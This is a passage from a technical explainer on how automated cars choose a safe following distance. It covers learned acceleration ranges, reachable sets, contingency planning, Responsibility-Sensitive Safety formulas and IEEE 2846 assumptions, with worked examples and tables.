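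A Gaussian process can also learn from longer recordings. In *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian-Process-Supported Dynamical Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bethge, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on measurements of real drivers at intersections, with separate models for turning left, turning right and going straight. The controller adds a margin to the safe distance based on the prediction's uncertainty, and ignores a manoeuvre once its estimated probability falls below a threshold. This controller, too, was tested in simulation.

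These models describe the average driver and include the differences between people in the uncertainty. Bethge and colleagues consider an accurate model of an individual driver almost impossible to obtain because people drive so differently. A follower that spends ten minutes behind the same car can collect more data about its driver than a vehicle that briefly meets another driver at an intersection. It could start with the average model and reduce the uncertainty about ordinary speed changes as it observes its leader, while keeping the original margin for hard braking.

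## Learning the range of the leader's accelerations

A follower can also learn the range of its leader's accelerations without estimating how likely each one is. If the leader has braked at up to 3 m/s² and sped up at up to 1 m/s², the learned range is −3 to 1 m/s². The follower then calculates the leader's reachable set, which contains every position and speed the leader could reach within a given time if its acceleration stays in that range. A plan that keeps the follower behind all of those positions avoids a collision as long as the leader's acceleration stays within the range.

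### A reachable set in one dimension

Suppose the leader is travelling at 30 m/s and its acceleration can take any value from $-a$ to $a$. After a time $t$, the distance $x$ it has travelled satisfies

$$30t - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 \;\le\; x \;\le\; 30t + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

The table shows how much the result depends on the range.

| Acceleration range | Speed after 2 s | Distance after 2 s | Spread of positions after 2 s | Spread after 4 s |
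|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 m/s² | 29.6 to 30.4 m/s | 59.6 to 60.4 m | 0.8 m | 3.2 m |
| ±1 m/s² | 28 to 32 m/s | 58 to 62 m | 4 m | 16 m |
| ±3 m/s² | 24 to 36 m/s | 54 to 66 m | 12 m | 48 m |

The range of positions the leader could reach grows with the square of the prediction time. Its possible speeds also depend on how far it has travelled. For example, if the leader starts at 30 m/s and its acceleration stays within ±3 m/s², it could be doing anything from 27.5 to 32.5 m/s after travelling 60 m in two seconds, but only 24 m/s after travelling 54 m in the same time.

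In steady following, only the rear edge of the set matters for avoiding a collision, because the follower cannot hit a leader that pulls away. Das and Ornik (2026) point out in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* that a planner often needs to know only how far another vehicle can move towards it. For a simulated small vehicle that can also steer, calculating the set for one direction was about three times as fast as calculating all of it. In a single lane, the left-hand side of the formula above is enough.

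Choosing the range is the difficult part. *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car whose tyres allow ±8 m/s² but whose driver uses only ±2 m/s². If the leader starts at 30 m/s, then after four seconds the rear edge of its possible positions is behind where it would be at constant speed by about 64 m with the first range and 16 m with the second.

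One way to keep the set small is to predict only a short time ahead. According to *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017), Volvo's City Safety system calculates where its own car could be in the next half second and checks whether a detected object is inside that area. It does this only below 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), because at higher speeds the set becomes so large that the system would intervene too often. A follower that plans several seconds ahead on a motorway needs a narrower range of accelerations, which it can try to learn from the leader.

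### The smallest ellipse around past accelerations

The most developed version of this idea comes from Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their automated car learns a range for each human-driven vehicle nearby. Those vehicles can change lanes, so the range covers acceleration both along and across the road, and its shape is an ellipse:

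$$(u-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu) \le 1$$

Here $u$ contains the two accelerations, $\mu$ is the centre of the ellipse, and $\Sigma$ sets its size and shape. Every 0.08 s, the software estimates the other vehicle's latest acceleration from its change in speed. The ellipse stays the same unless the new value is outside it, in which case the software calculates the smallest ellipse that contains both the old ellipse and the new value.

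This rule keeps the calculation short, because the software never has to go back through old readings. It also makes the ride smoother. If the range changed with every reading, the set of acceptable plans would keep changing too, and the car might repeatedly speed up and slow down.

When an ellipse expands to include a new acceleration, it can also grow in directions where the car ahead has done nothing new. Suppose the ellipse initially extends to ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it, and the car then brakes at 2 m/s² without steering. The smallest new ellipse runs from −2 to about +0.7 m/s² along the road, although the car has not accelerated forward any harder than before. In one dimension, the new range would be −2 to 0.2 m/s².

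The software builds the reachable set one time step at a time:

$$\mathcal{R}_{k+1} = A\,\mathcal{R}_k \oplus B\,\mathcal{U}$$

The matrix $A$ moves every position and speed in the current set $\mathcal{R}_k$ forward by one step. $B$ converts each acceleration in the learned range $\mathcal{U}$ into a change in position and speed, and $\oplus$ adds every possible change to every possible starting point. The first set already has some width because it includes sensor uncertainty. Yang and colleagues also enlarge each set to the nearest convenient ellipse and add the dimensions of both vehicles.

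These approximations all make the set larger than necessary, which is safe but sometimes wasteful. The calculation also does not account for a braking car stopping at zero speed. For a leader moving at 3 m/s in a queue, with a range of ±3 m/s², the set after four seconds extends to 12 m behind the leader's current position, but a leader braking at 3 m/s² would actually stop after 1.5 m and stay there.

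### One plan for efficiency and one for safety

Even a well-chosen range can make a car too cautious if the car has to find one plan that suits everything the other driver might do. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate two four-second plans at once. The efficient plan assumes the other vehicle will hold its current speed, while the safe plan must stay outside the whole reachable set. The two plans must be identical for the first five steps, or 0.4 s, and can then differ.

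The efficient plan and the safe plan share their first step, and the car carries out only that step before replanning, so it can follow the efficient plan while always having a safe one available.

The same idea works in ordinary following. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and the leader's learned range is ±3 m/s². After four seconds, the rear edge of the reachable set is 24 m behind where the leader would be if it held its speed. A follower with a single plan would have to slow at about 0.5 m/s² immediately, even though the leader has not braked. A follower with two plans can hold its speed for the next 0.4 s. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s² during that time, the follower can then brake equally hard, and the gap shrinks by only 4.6 m by the end of the four seconds.

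At the end of the four-second plan, the follower would still be 1.2 m/s faster than the leader, so the plan needs a separate rule for how it ends. Yang and colleagues require each plan to end in a state from which a fallback such as controlled braking keeps the car safe. They assume that other drivers will not then do anything extreme enough to make the fallback fail.

Researchers call this approach contingency planning. Early versions gave a car a "Plan B" for a sudden loss of grip, according to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares two authors with the Yang study. Fixing the moment when the plans separate can make a car either too cautious or too slow to react, according to the review.

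Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated junction. With a shared segment of up to 10 steps, the car drove more assertively, which could reduce its safety margin when another driver did something unexpected. With 20 steps or more, it often slowed in advance and waited until the other driver's intention was clear. Giving the safe plan more weight also made the car slow earlier.

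### A cut-in on a recorded motorway

The main test used one scene from the NGSIM recordings of Californian motorways, the source of the noisy tracks that Thiemann and colleagues repaired. A car in the leftmost lane moves one lane to the right, pauses, and then abruptly moves right again just as the automated car arrives. The simulated automated car started at 20 m/s. The researchers varied its initial time gap to the other car from 4.5 to 5.5 s in steps of 0.1 s and ran each case three times, for a total of 33 runs per planner.

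They compared their planner with two modified versions of it and two earlier designs. The table also gives the peak sideways jerk, the highest rate at which the sideways acceleration changes, as a measure of comfort.

| Planner | Collisions | Closest distance | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single constant-speed prediction | 27.27% | 0.31 m | 19.86 m/s | 3.21 m/s³ |
| Fixed worst-case limits of ±3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.75 m/s | 7.08 m/s³ |
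| Learned range with two plans | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.31 m/s | 3.13 m/s³ |
| Earlier design, constant-speed prediction | 18.18% | 0.35 m | 20.21 m/s | 3.83 m/s³ |
| Earlier design, learned range with one plan | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.28 m/s | 10.23 m/s³ |

The collision rates correspond to 9 and 6 of the 33 runs. The closest distance is probably an average over the runs, since it is above zero even for planners that collided.

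The design with a learned range and two plans was almost as fast as the single prediction and had no collisions. It was also 23% faster than the version with fixed limits. The design in the last row updated its range in the same way but had only one plan, and it was the slowest of the five. This suggests that learning the range was not enough by itself. However, that design also used different optimisation software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second plan.

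The absence of collisions in 33 runs is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The runs were not fully independent, because each replayed the same cut-in with a slightly different starting gap. Even if they had been, a true collision rate of up to about 9% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

A cut-in also differs from steady following because the other car arrives from the side, the encounter lasts a few seconds, and the automated car can steer away as well as brake. A following car may spend ten minutes behind the same driver, and its main danger is that the leader brakes hard. The test shows that the method can adapt quickly to an unexpected lane change, but a leader in steady traffic could still brake much harder than any car in the test did.

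Sensor noise reduced the benefit. Making the variance of the noise five times as large lowered the mean speed to 16.4 m/s. Noise that occasionally produces very large errors lowered it to 14.6 m/s, which is slower than the planner with fixed limits under normal noise. There were still no collisions. The speeds probably fell because a single false reading can widen the range, whereas an average would smooth it out. In the earlier example, where the follower's radar briefly switched to a lorry in the next lane, the false braking of 2.9 m/s² would become part of the leader's range.

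Yang and colleagues also tested the planner on two robotic cars at one-tenth scale. One car tried to overtake the other at 3 m/s while the other moved into its path. In the first scenario, the second car swerved erratically because the researchers had modified its hardware, and in the second scenario it moved across steadily. The learned range grew quickly for the erratic car and stayed smaller for the steady one, so the overtaking car left more room around the erratic car. There were no collisions. The experiments show that the method runs in real time on a physical vehicle, but they relied on a laboratory motion-capture system for the cars' positions, which are much harder to measure from a moving car.

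### When the guarantee applies

The study proves that the safe plan avoids a collision as long as the other driver's accelerations stay inside the learned range. It also proves that the software will keep finding a safe plan, but only if the range does not change during the four seconds each plan covers. The proof therefore does not cover the most important plans, which are those made in the last four seconds before a driver does something new.

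In the tests, the range started at only ±0.2 m/s² along the road, which Yang and colleagues describe as a deliberate underestimate. It grows only after the driver's acceleration has gone beyond it. Suppose a follower has spent ten minutes behind the steady driver from the first section and has learned a range of ±1 m/s². After four seconds, the rear edge of the predicted reachable set is 8 m behind where the leader would be at constant speed. If a deer runs out and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, the leader ends up about 64 m behind that point. The software can widen the range as soon as it measures the braking, but this does not lengthen the gap.

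Surprises like this are a normal result of learning from extremes. If a driver's braking events are independent and similar in kind, each one is equally likely to be the hardest. After $n$ events, the probability that the next one is harder than all of them is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The driver who brakes every half minute brakes 20 times in ten minutes, so the next braking event has about a 5% chance of being the hardest yet. For the driver who has braked once, the chance is 50%. The formula does not limit how much harder the next event can be, and an emergency stop is a different kind of event from slowing for traffic.

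Zhou and colleagues, whose earlier method also learns a range while driving, acknowledge this limitation. They write that their method "in theory, does not guarantee safety" and instead relies on past data to achieve approximately safe behaviour. If the other vehicle has only driven at constant speed, the learned range is zero, and the method predicts that the vehicle will continue at that speed.

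The Yang study's tests also used different settings from its proofs. The tests described each plan with a much simpler curve than the proofs, which use one flexible enough to match at least 50 separate points. The tests also used 0.8 instead of 1 for the parameter that controls how quickly the car may approach the reachable set. That parameter had little effect in simulation, where values from 0.2 to 1 all gave closest distances of about 1.5 m. The researchers expect the proof to extend to simpler curves joined end to end.

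### Starting from the worst case

Yang and colleagues answer the concern about the small starting range by noting that the designer can start with worst-case accelerations instead. The guarantee would then cover everything the driver could do within those limits. However, the range never contracts, so a follower that starts with the worst case would learn nothing and drive more slowly. In the cut-in test, the planner with fixed limits averaged 15.75 m/s, compared with 19.31 m/s for the planner that learns the range.

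Those limits were also mild for a "worst case". The planner assumed that other vehicles would never brake harder than 3 m/s², which is the first driver's everyday braking on the motorway. With a limit of 8 m/s², the reachable set would have been more than twice as wide, and the car would probably have driven even more slowly.

In steady following, the rear edge of the reachable set depends only on the hardest braking in the range. Fixing that value at the worst case makes the required gap the same behind every driver, as the terminal set did in the previous section. A sensible compromise would use the learned range in the efficient plan and fixed worst-case braking in the safe one. The follower could then leave extra room behind a driver who often brakes at 3 m/s² and still be able to stop behind a calm driver who brakes hard for the first time.

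### Letting the range shrink

A range that never contracts has the opposite problem to the shrink-only ambiguity sets in the previous section. If a calm driver brakes once at 6 m/s² for a deer, the follower will treat braking that hard as normal for that driver for the rest of the trip. As with the other methods, the follower also has to start learning again when the leader changes.

Zhou and colleagues compared a version that keeps only the latest 30 readings with one that keeps them all. A simulated vehicle moved gently for 50 steps and aggressively for the next 50. Both versions responded one step after the change. By the end, the range from the 30-reading version covered only the aggressive movements.

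Forgetting is riskier when a driver changes from aggressive to calm. At ten readings a second, 30 readings cover only three seconds, so after three seconds at a steady speed the range would be close to zero, even if the leader had braked hard a minute earlier. A window of several minutes would be more useful for learning a driver's habits but would still rarely include an emergency stop.

Zhou and colleagues compared their learned range with two alternatives in 300 simulations of a small robotic car avoiding another vehicle in a confined area. They used the version that keeps all readings because each run was short. The table gives the share of runs without a collision for two planning horizons.

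| Planner | Looking 2.5 s ahead | Looking 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Learned range | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-case range | 98.3% | 100% |
| Constant-speed prediction | 40.3% | 30.7% |

The worst-case planner's few collisions were with the edge of the area, because the other vehicle's reachable set had grown so large that it left the car too little space to drive in. On a motorway, a follower can usually drop back, so an overly wide acceleration range is more likely to make it leave an unnecessarily large gap than to cause a crash.

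### Leaving out unusual driving

Ignoring the most unusual behaviour in the data also narrows the range. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues did this with whole trajectories instead of separate accelerations. Their method finds the smallest region that contains a chosen share of a driver's recorded trajectories and rejects the rest as outliers. They recorded ten people making 1,000 lane changes in a driving simulator and checked how many new trajectories stayed inside the region.

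With all the data included, the region contained 98% of new lane-keeping paths and 84% of new lane-changing paths. Letting the method reject 10% of the data lowered these shares to 72% and 68%. It also shrank the lane-changing region from 89% to 57% of the size of a general-purpose reachable set.

Rejecting outliers is reasonable for predicting what a driver will probably do, but it removes the wrong data for avoiding collisions, because the method is likely to treat a sudden stop as an outlier. Even the region built from all the recordings missed 2% of ordinary lane-keeping.

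### Inferring limits from willingness to yield

*Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) narrows the range by estimating why a driver is accelerating or braking. The method starts with a predicted path for the other car, then uses the driver's last two seconds of acceleration to update the probability that they are willing to give way. A driver who is slowing to let the automated car go first is unlikely to accelerate hard into its path, so the method can exclude that possibility.

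The software considers 200 possible acceleration patterns and selects them, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches 90%. For each pattern, it has already calculated the situations in which the car ahead could cause a collision despite the automated car's best response. If the two cars enter one of those situations, a safety controller takes over.

The researchers tested this method on 15 recorded encounters between pairs of cars at a roundabout, all of which had ended safely. It intervened in four, whereas a method based only on the predicted path would have intervened in nine, and one that allowed for every physically possible acceleration would have intervened in all 15. Since none of the encounters was dangerous, the test measured false alarms and could not show whether the method would miss a real emergency. Tian and colleagues note that they used few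 encounters and only one location.

A driver's willingness to yield is less informative when one car is following another, because the leader usually has nothing to negotiate with the car behind. A considerate driver will also brake as hard as anyone else for a child in the road. Willingness to yield could still help to predict gentler braking, for example when a leader that has already let two cars merge approaches another slip road.

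## Choosing a gap for braking that has not been observed

The designer has to choose a worst-case braking assumption for both the risk-averse controller and the planner with a learned range. This assumption largely sets the smallest safe gap, and a difference of 2 m/s² can determine whether an emergency stop ends in a crash.

### Comparing two stopping distances

The best-known method for turning such an assumption into a gap is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced RSS as a set of driving rules in mathematical form, one of which is not to hit the car in front.

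Suppose the leader brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The follower needs a response time $\rho$ before its brakes act, and in the worst case it is still speeding up at $a_{\max}$ during that time. The derivation has three steps:

1. During the response time, the follower travels $v_F\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_F + a_{\max}\rho$.
2. It then brakes at $b_F$ and travels a further $(v_F + a_{\max}\rho)^2 / 2b_F$ before it stops.
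3. The leader brakes at $b_L$ and stops after $v_L^2 / 2b_L$.

The gap must cover the difference between the follower's total distance and the leader's:

$$s_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_F\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}\right\}$$

Here $b_F$ is the minimum braking the follower can count on, and $b_L$ is the hardest braking assumed for the leader.

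For example, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the follower takes 0.5 s to respond, holds its speed during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The follower travels 15 m before it brakes and 75 m while braking. A leader that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 56.25 m, so the gap must be at least 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 m. If the leader can brake at only 6 m/s², it also needs 75 m to stop, so a gap of 15 m is enough.

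*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) proves that the formula prevents a collision if the leader is assumed to brake harder than the follower. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the follower has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that the RSS safety conditions are optimal. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error in the original derivation.

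The proofs leave open which numbers to use. The table applies the formula to two cars at 30 m/s with values from several works.

| Values from | Response time | Follower's acceleration | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 s | 0 | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 33.75 m |
| Hasuo | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 69.9 m |
| German motorway study | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 53.4 m |
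| UN Regulation 157 model | 0.75 s | 0 | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 33.2 m |

Hasuo's gap is the longest because the follower brakes comfortably instead of as hard as it can. The motorway values come from *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which chose the follower's braking so that the gap would roughly match the German rule of thumb of leaving half the speedometer reading in metres (54 m at 108 km/h). The last row uses values that *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. That model also adds 2 m for the distance between the cars once they have stopped.

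### A crash from a gap of 15 metres

Suppose the designer assumed the leader would never brake harder than 6 m/s², so the follower keeps a gap of 15 m. The leader then brakes at 8 m/s².

In the half second before the follower responds, the leader slows to 26 m/s and the gap shrinks by 1 m. The follower then brakes at 6 m/s², but the leader is still slowing faster, so the closing speed rises by 2 m/s every second. After another $t$ seconds, the gap has shrunk by a further $4t + t^2$ metres, which equals the remaining 14 m when $t = 2.24$. The follower hits the leader about 2.7 s after the leader began to brake, at a closing speed of about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h).

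The table shows what happens with other gaps if everything else stays the same.

| Gap | Time until impact | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.3 s | 5.7 m/s |
| 15 m | 2.7 s | 8.5 m/s |
| 25 m | 3.8 s | 10.2 m/s |
| 30 m | 4.4 s | 6.7 m/s |
| 33.75 m | No impact | – |

A gap that is slightly too short can lead to a harder impact than a very short one, because the difference in speed has more time to build up. With a 25 m gap, the follower hits a leader that has already stopped.

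### When the assumed braking is gentle

The hardest braking the follower has measured can be too gentle to use for choosing a safe gap. For the driver who brakes every half minute, it could be 3 m/s². At this rate the leader would need 150 m to stop, while the follower needs 90 m, including the distance it travels while responding. The formula then gives a gap of −60 m, which is rounded up to zero.

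A gap of zero is wrong because the follower would hit the leader during the response time. The final positions look safe, with the follower stopped behind the leader, but the follower would have to pass through the leader before stopping there. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) therefore adds the condition that the follower must stay behind the leader throughout the stop.

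When the follower has the better brakes, the gap can be smallest part-way through, at the moment when the speeds become equal. For two cars that start at the same speed, with no acceleration during the response, the extra condition requires a gap of

$$s_{\min} = \frac{b_F\,b_L\,\rho^2}{2\,(b_F - b_L)}$$

This applies if the follower would stop before the leader does. In the example, that means an assumed leader braking below about 5.5 m/s².

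| Assumed leader braking | Gap from the stopping distances | Gap if the follower must stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0 | 0.75 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0 | 3.75 m |
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 15 m |
| 7 m/s² | 25.7 m | 25.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 33.75 m | 33.75 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 45 m |

The corrected formula is sound, but with an assumed braking rate of 3 m/s², it allows a follower at 108 km/h to drive 75 cm behind the leader. If the leader then braked at 8 m/s², the cars would collide in 0.43 s, before the follower had begun to brake.

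Systems that use only the current closing speed have a similar weakness. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually acts when the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls to one or two seconds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car at 10 m/s behind one at 9.99 m/s. With a threshold of 2 s, the system would not brake until the gap was 2 cm.

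### Why ordinary braking cannot set the limit

A driver's everyday braking mostly reflects traffic and habit, but an emergency stop usually has an outside cause, such as a deer or a crash further ahead. Observing ten minutes of calm driving is therefore little help in predicting when the next emergency stop will come.

Statistics can show just how little. Suppose an event has a probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, for the probability of an event that has not happened:

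$$p \le \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The frequent braker brakes 20 times in ten minutes. If none of those was an emergency stop, the follower can conclude only that emergency stops make up less than about 15% of this driver's braking. Ten minutes without an emergency stop is also consistent with a rate of up to 18 an hour. To show that a driver makes fewer than one emergency stop per 100 hours, a follower would have to spend 300 hours behind that driver without seeing one.

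Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reason similarly about testing automated cars. If a failure has probability $p$ per hour, $1/p$ hours of testing have at least a 13.5% chance of missing it. For a very rare failure, the chance is about 37%.

Even these limits are optimistic for a follower, because successive braking events share the same driver, road and weather and so are not independent. The calculation also puts no limit on how hard the leader will brake.

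Recorded driving shows how much the two kinds of braking differ. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) analysed almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. They found 328 cases of a car following another vehicle and treated the hardest braking by any leading vehicle, 2.01 m/s², as the most designers should expect.

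*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) compares that figure with emergency decelerations of 6.0 and 6.5 m/s² from other work. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) compares the IDM's typical comfortable braking of 1.67 m/s² with about 9 m/s² for emergency braking on a dry road. In these comparisons, emergency braking is three to five times as hard as everyday braking.

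Cars can brake harder than the Aachen figure. In the same recordings, a cyclist ahead of a car braked at up to 2.46 m/s², about 22% harder than the figure for motor vehicles. Most likely no driver needed to make an emergency stop in front of another car during those three hours.

If a follower assumed that the leader would brake at no more than 2.01 m/s², it would need a gap of only 0.4 m at 50 km/h, with the same brakes and response time as before. If the leader braked at 6.5 m/s², the follower would need 8.2 m. Adding more ordinary recordings would raise the observed maximum gradually, but the designer would not know how far it remained below the true worst case.

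### A reasonable limit or a physical maximum

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues against assuming the hardest braking that is physically possible, even though this would avoid guessing how hard the leader might brake. A follower that had to be safe behind any vehicle would have to treat every leader as a race car, so it would leave very long gaps, slow down traffic and annoy other drivers.

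*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) makes the same objection with a race car that brakes at 4g, or about 39 m/s². Allowing for such braking in the worked example would raise the gap from 33.75 to 78.5 m. With cars 5 m long travelling at 30 m/s, one lane could then carry about 1,300 vehicles an hour, down from about 2,800. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a long gap, which shortens it again.

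A leader that hits a fallen boulder can stop even faster than a race car, almost instantly, and the follower would then need its full 90 m. Hasuo excludes such events with his "no comet" assumption, which says that the follower is not responsible for the collision if a comet stops the leader instantly.

Choosing the gap is a judgement about responsibility as well as physics. RSS aims to ensure that the automated car does not cause a crash, but an occupant might reasonably care more about never being in one. A designer who assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² accepts that the follower may hit a leader that brakes at 9 m/s², and should be able to say how often that is likely to happen.

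IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, gives designers a common framework for these decisions. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the aim is to make automated vehicles safer without constraining them unnecessarily. The standard describes common driving situations and lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider in each. For a car driving behind another vehicle, Certad and colleagues identify only one assumption, the leader's maximum deceleration.

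These assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. Certad and colleagues use a definition that requires the behaviour to be technically possible and to have "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". An emergency stop at 8 m/s² meets both conditions, even if a particular driver has never made one. Taking the maximum deceleration from three hours of recordings therefore sets the limit too low, although the method follows the standard's general approach.

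IEEE's working group on the behaviour of automated vehicles notes that the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose values for the assumptions. According to IEEE (2024), it also includes ways to update the values as a situation develops and to check them against the safety model's output. This allows the values to be learned, provided that the designer can show the updated value is still foreseeable.

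### Roads, tyres and brakes

Koopman and colleagues, who checked and extended RSS in a study funded by Intel, question whether any single set of values can work. They point out that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1g (9.8 m/s²), but that some can, and that an owner can fit better tyres or brakes. Braking also depends on the strength of the driver's leg. If the leader braked at exactly 1g in the worked example, the follower would need a gap of 44 m, 10 m more than the assumption of 8 m/s² provides.

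The follower's own braking is just as uncertain. Its brakes may be worn, wet or overheated, and its tyres may be cold. If the follower's guaranteed braking falls from 6 to 5 m/s², the gap has to grow from 33.75 to 48.75 m. Curves also reduce braking, because the tyres use some of their grip for turning. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², which raises the original 33.75 m gap to 37.4 m.

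The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. In snow, the leader might brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. An average friction value for the road would hide this difference.

Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for different ranges of braking. They assumed that both cars start at 25 m/s and that the follower takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at 0.3g until then. Each gap covers the worst combination of braking within its ranges.

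| Leader's braking | Follower brakes at 0.05–0.1g | Follower brakes at 0.3–0.4g | Follower brakes at 0.6–1.0g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3g | 621.0 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.5–0.6g | 674.1 m | 78.8 m | 19.3 m |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| Over 1g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

The last row has no upper limit, and its values match a leader that stops instantly. The follower's own grip matters even more. A follower on ice needs a gap of more than 600 m whatever the leader does, which no one would accept on a dry road.

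Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, called micro operational design domains, such as a flat, dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice. For each category, the designer proves that the gap is safe for the stated limits on braking. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right category, which it can judge from weather reports, maps and messages from other vehicles.

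They deliberately avoid putting probability distributions into the RSS formula because the result would no longer be a proof. They also warn that calling a value a worst case when it is only probably true "simply buries the problem". A limit based on ten minutes of data on a leader's braking would be only probably true.

### A proof that covers comfortable braking

A proof of safety can also depend on a limit that ordinary drivers exceed. In the second part of his study, Jin develops a car-following model in which the follower constantly plans for the leader to brake to a stop at a chosen rate $\beta_L$. It has two main modes:

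- **Normal driving.** The follower aims for a set time gap, within comfortable limits on acceleration and braking.
- **Comfortable braking.** If the predicted stop would leave the cars closer together than the follower prefers, it brakes at $v_F^2/2B$, where $B$ is the distance it has left for stopping.

The proof shows that a follower starting in either mode will never collide or brake harder than its comfortable limit $\beta$, as long as the leader brakes no harder than $\beta_L$. In a simulated approach to a stationary car, with $\beta$ set to 1.67 m/s², the follower began to brake about 300 m away and stopped smoothly. However, its braking started abruptly because the model does not limit how fast acceleration can change.

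In the proof, Jin assumes that the follower can brake at least as hard as the leader, but one step holds only if the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, so the proof works only when the two rates are equal. If both are 1.67 m/s², the guarantee would not cover the frequent braker's everyday slowdowns at 3 m/s², let alone emergency braking.

Jin says that emergency braking is outside the model's scope. At 30 m/s, a follower that took 1 s to react and never braked harder than 1.67 m/s² would need a gap of 243 m to be safe behind a leader braking at 8 m/s². A practical follower therefore needs separate braking limits for comfortable driving and for emergencies.

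### A fixed floor with a learned margin above it

A defensible way to combine learning with safety is to split the gap into two parts:

$$s_{\text{target}} = s_{\text{floor}} + m, \qquad m \ge 0$$

The RSS formula gives the floor $s_{\text{floor}}$, using a fixed worst-case braking assumption and requiring that the follower stay behind the leader throughout. The floor depends on the two speeds and the road conditions but not on the leader's habits. The margin $m$ depends on what the follower has learned and is never negative.

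A floor based on 8 m/s² is 33.75 m for both drivers. The margin is 11.25 m for the steady driver from the first section and 26.25 m for the frequent braker, which makes the total gaps 45 m and 60 m. If the follower confuses the two drivers, the ride is somewhat less comfortable or the gap is longer than necessary, but the gap is still long enough for an emergency stop within the stated limits.

The larger margin is useful because the floor rises whenever the leader slows down. Suppose the frequent braker slows from 30 to 24 m/s at 3 m/s² while the follower holds its speed. Over those two seconds, the floor rises from 33.75 to 54 m. A follower that started 60 m behind now has 54 m left, which puts it exactly at the floor, while one that started 45 m behind would have reached the floor after 0.9 s.

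When the gap reaches the floor, RSS requires the follower to brake at $b_F$ or more until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. With the shorter gap, the follower would have to start slowing within a second or brake hard for an everyday slowdown. Behind the steady driver, 45 m is enough, because if that driver lifts off the accelerator and slows at 0.5 m/s², the follower has four seconds before the gap reaches the floor.

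Learning can also make the braking smoother. The basic formula assumes the brakes reach full force at once. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a version in which braking builds up steadily, so that a driver-assistance system can step in early and gently. If the braking in the worked example builds up by 2 m/s² every second, the gap has to be 76.5 m instead of 33.75 m. A follower that expects its leader to slow soon could stop accelerating and let the gap grow towards 76.5 m.

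The follower can also learn that its floor is too low. If it measures the leader braking at 9 m/s², and the reading is not a sensor error, it should use at least that value from then on, which raises the gap to 40 m. It should not lower the floor just because the leader has not braked hard.

UN Regulation 157, as reproduced by Lexploria, sets a simpler minimum following distance, which is the automated vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap from a table. The calculation does not use the leader's past braking.

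### What it would take to lower the floor

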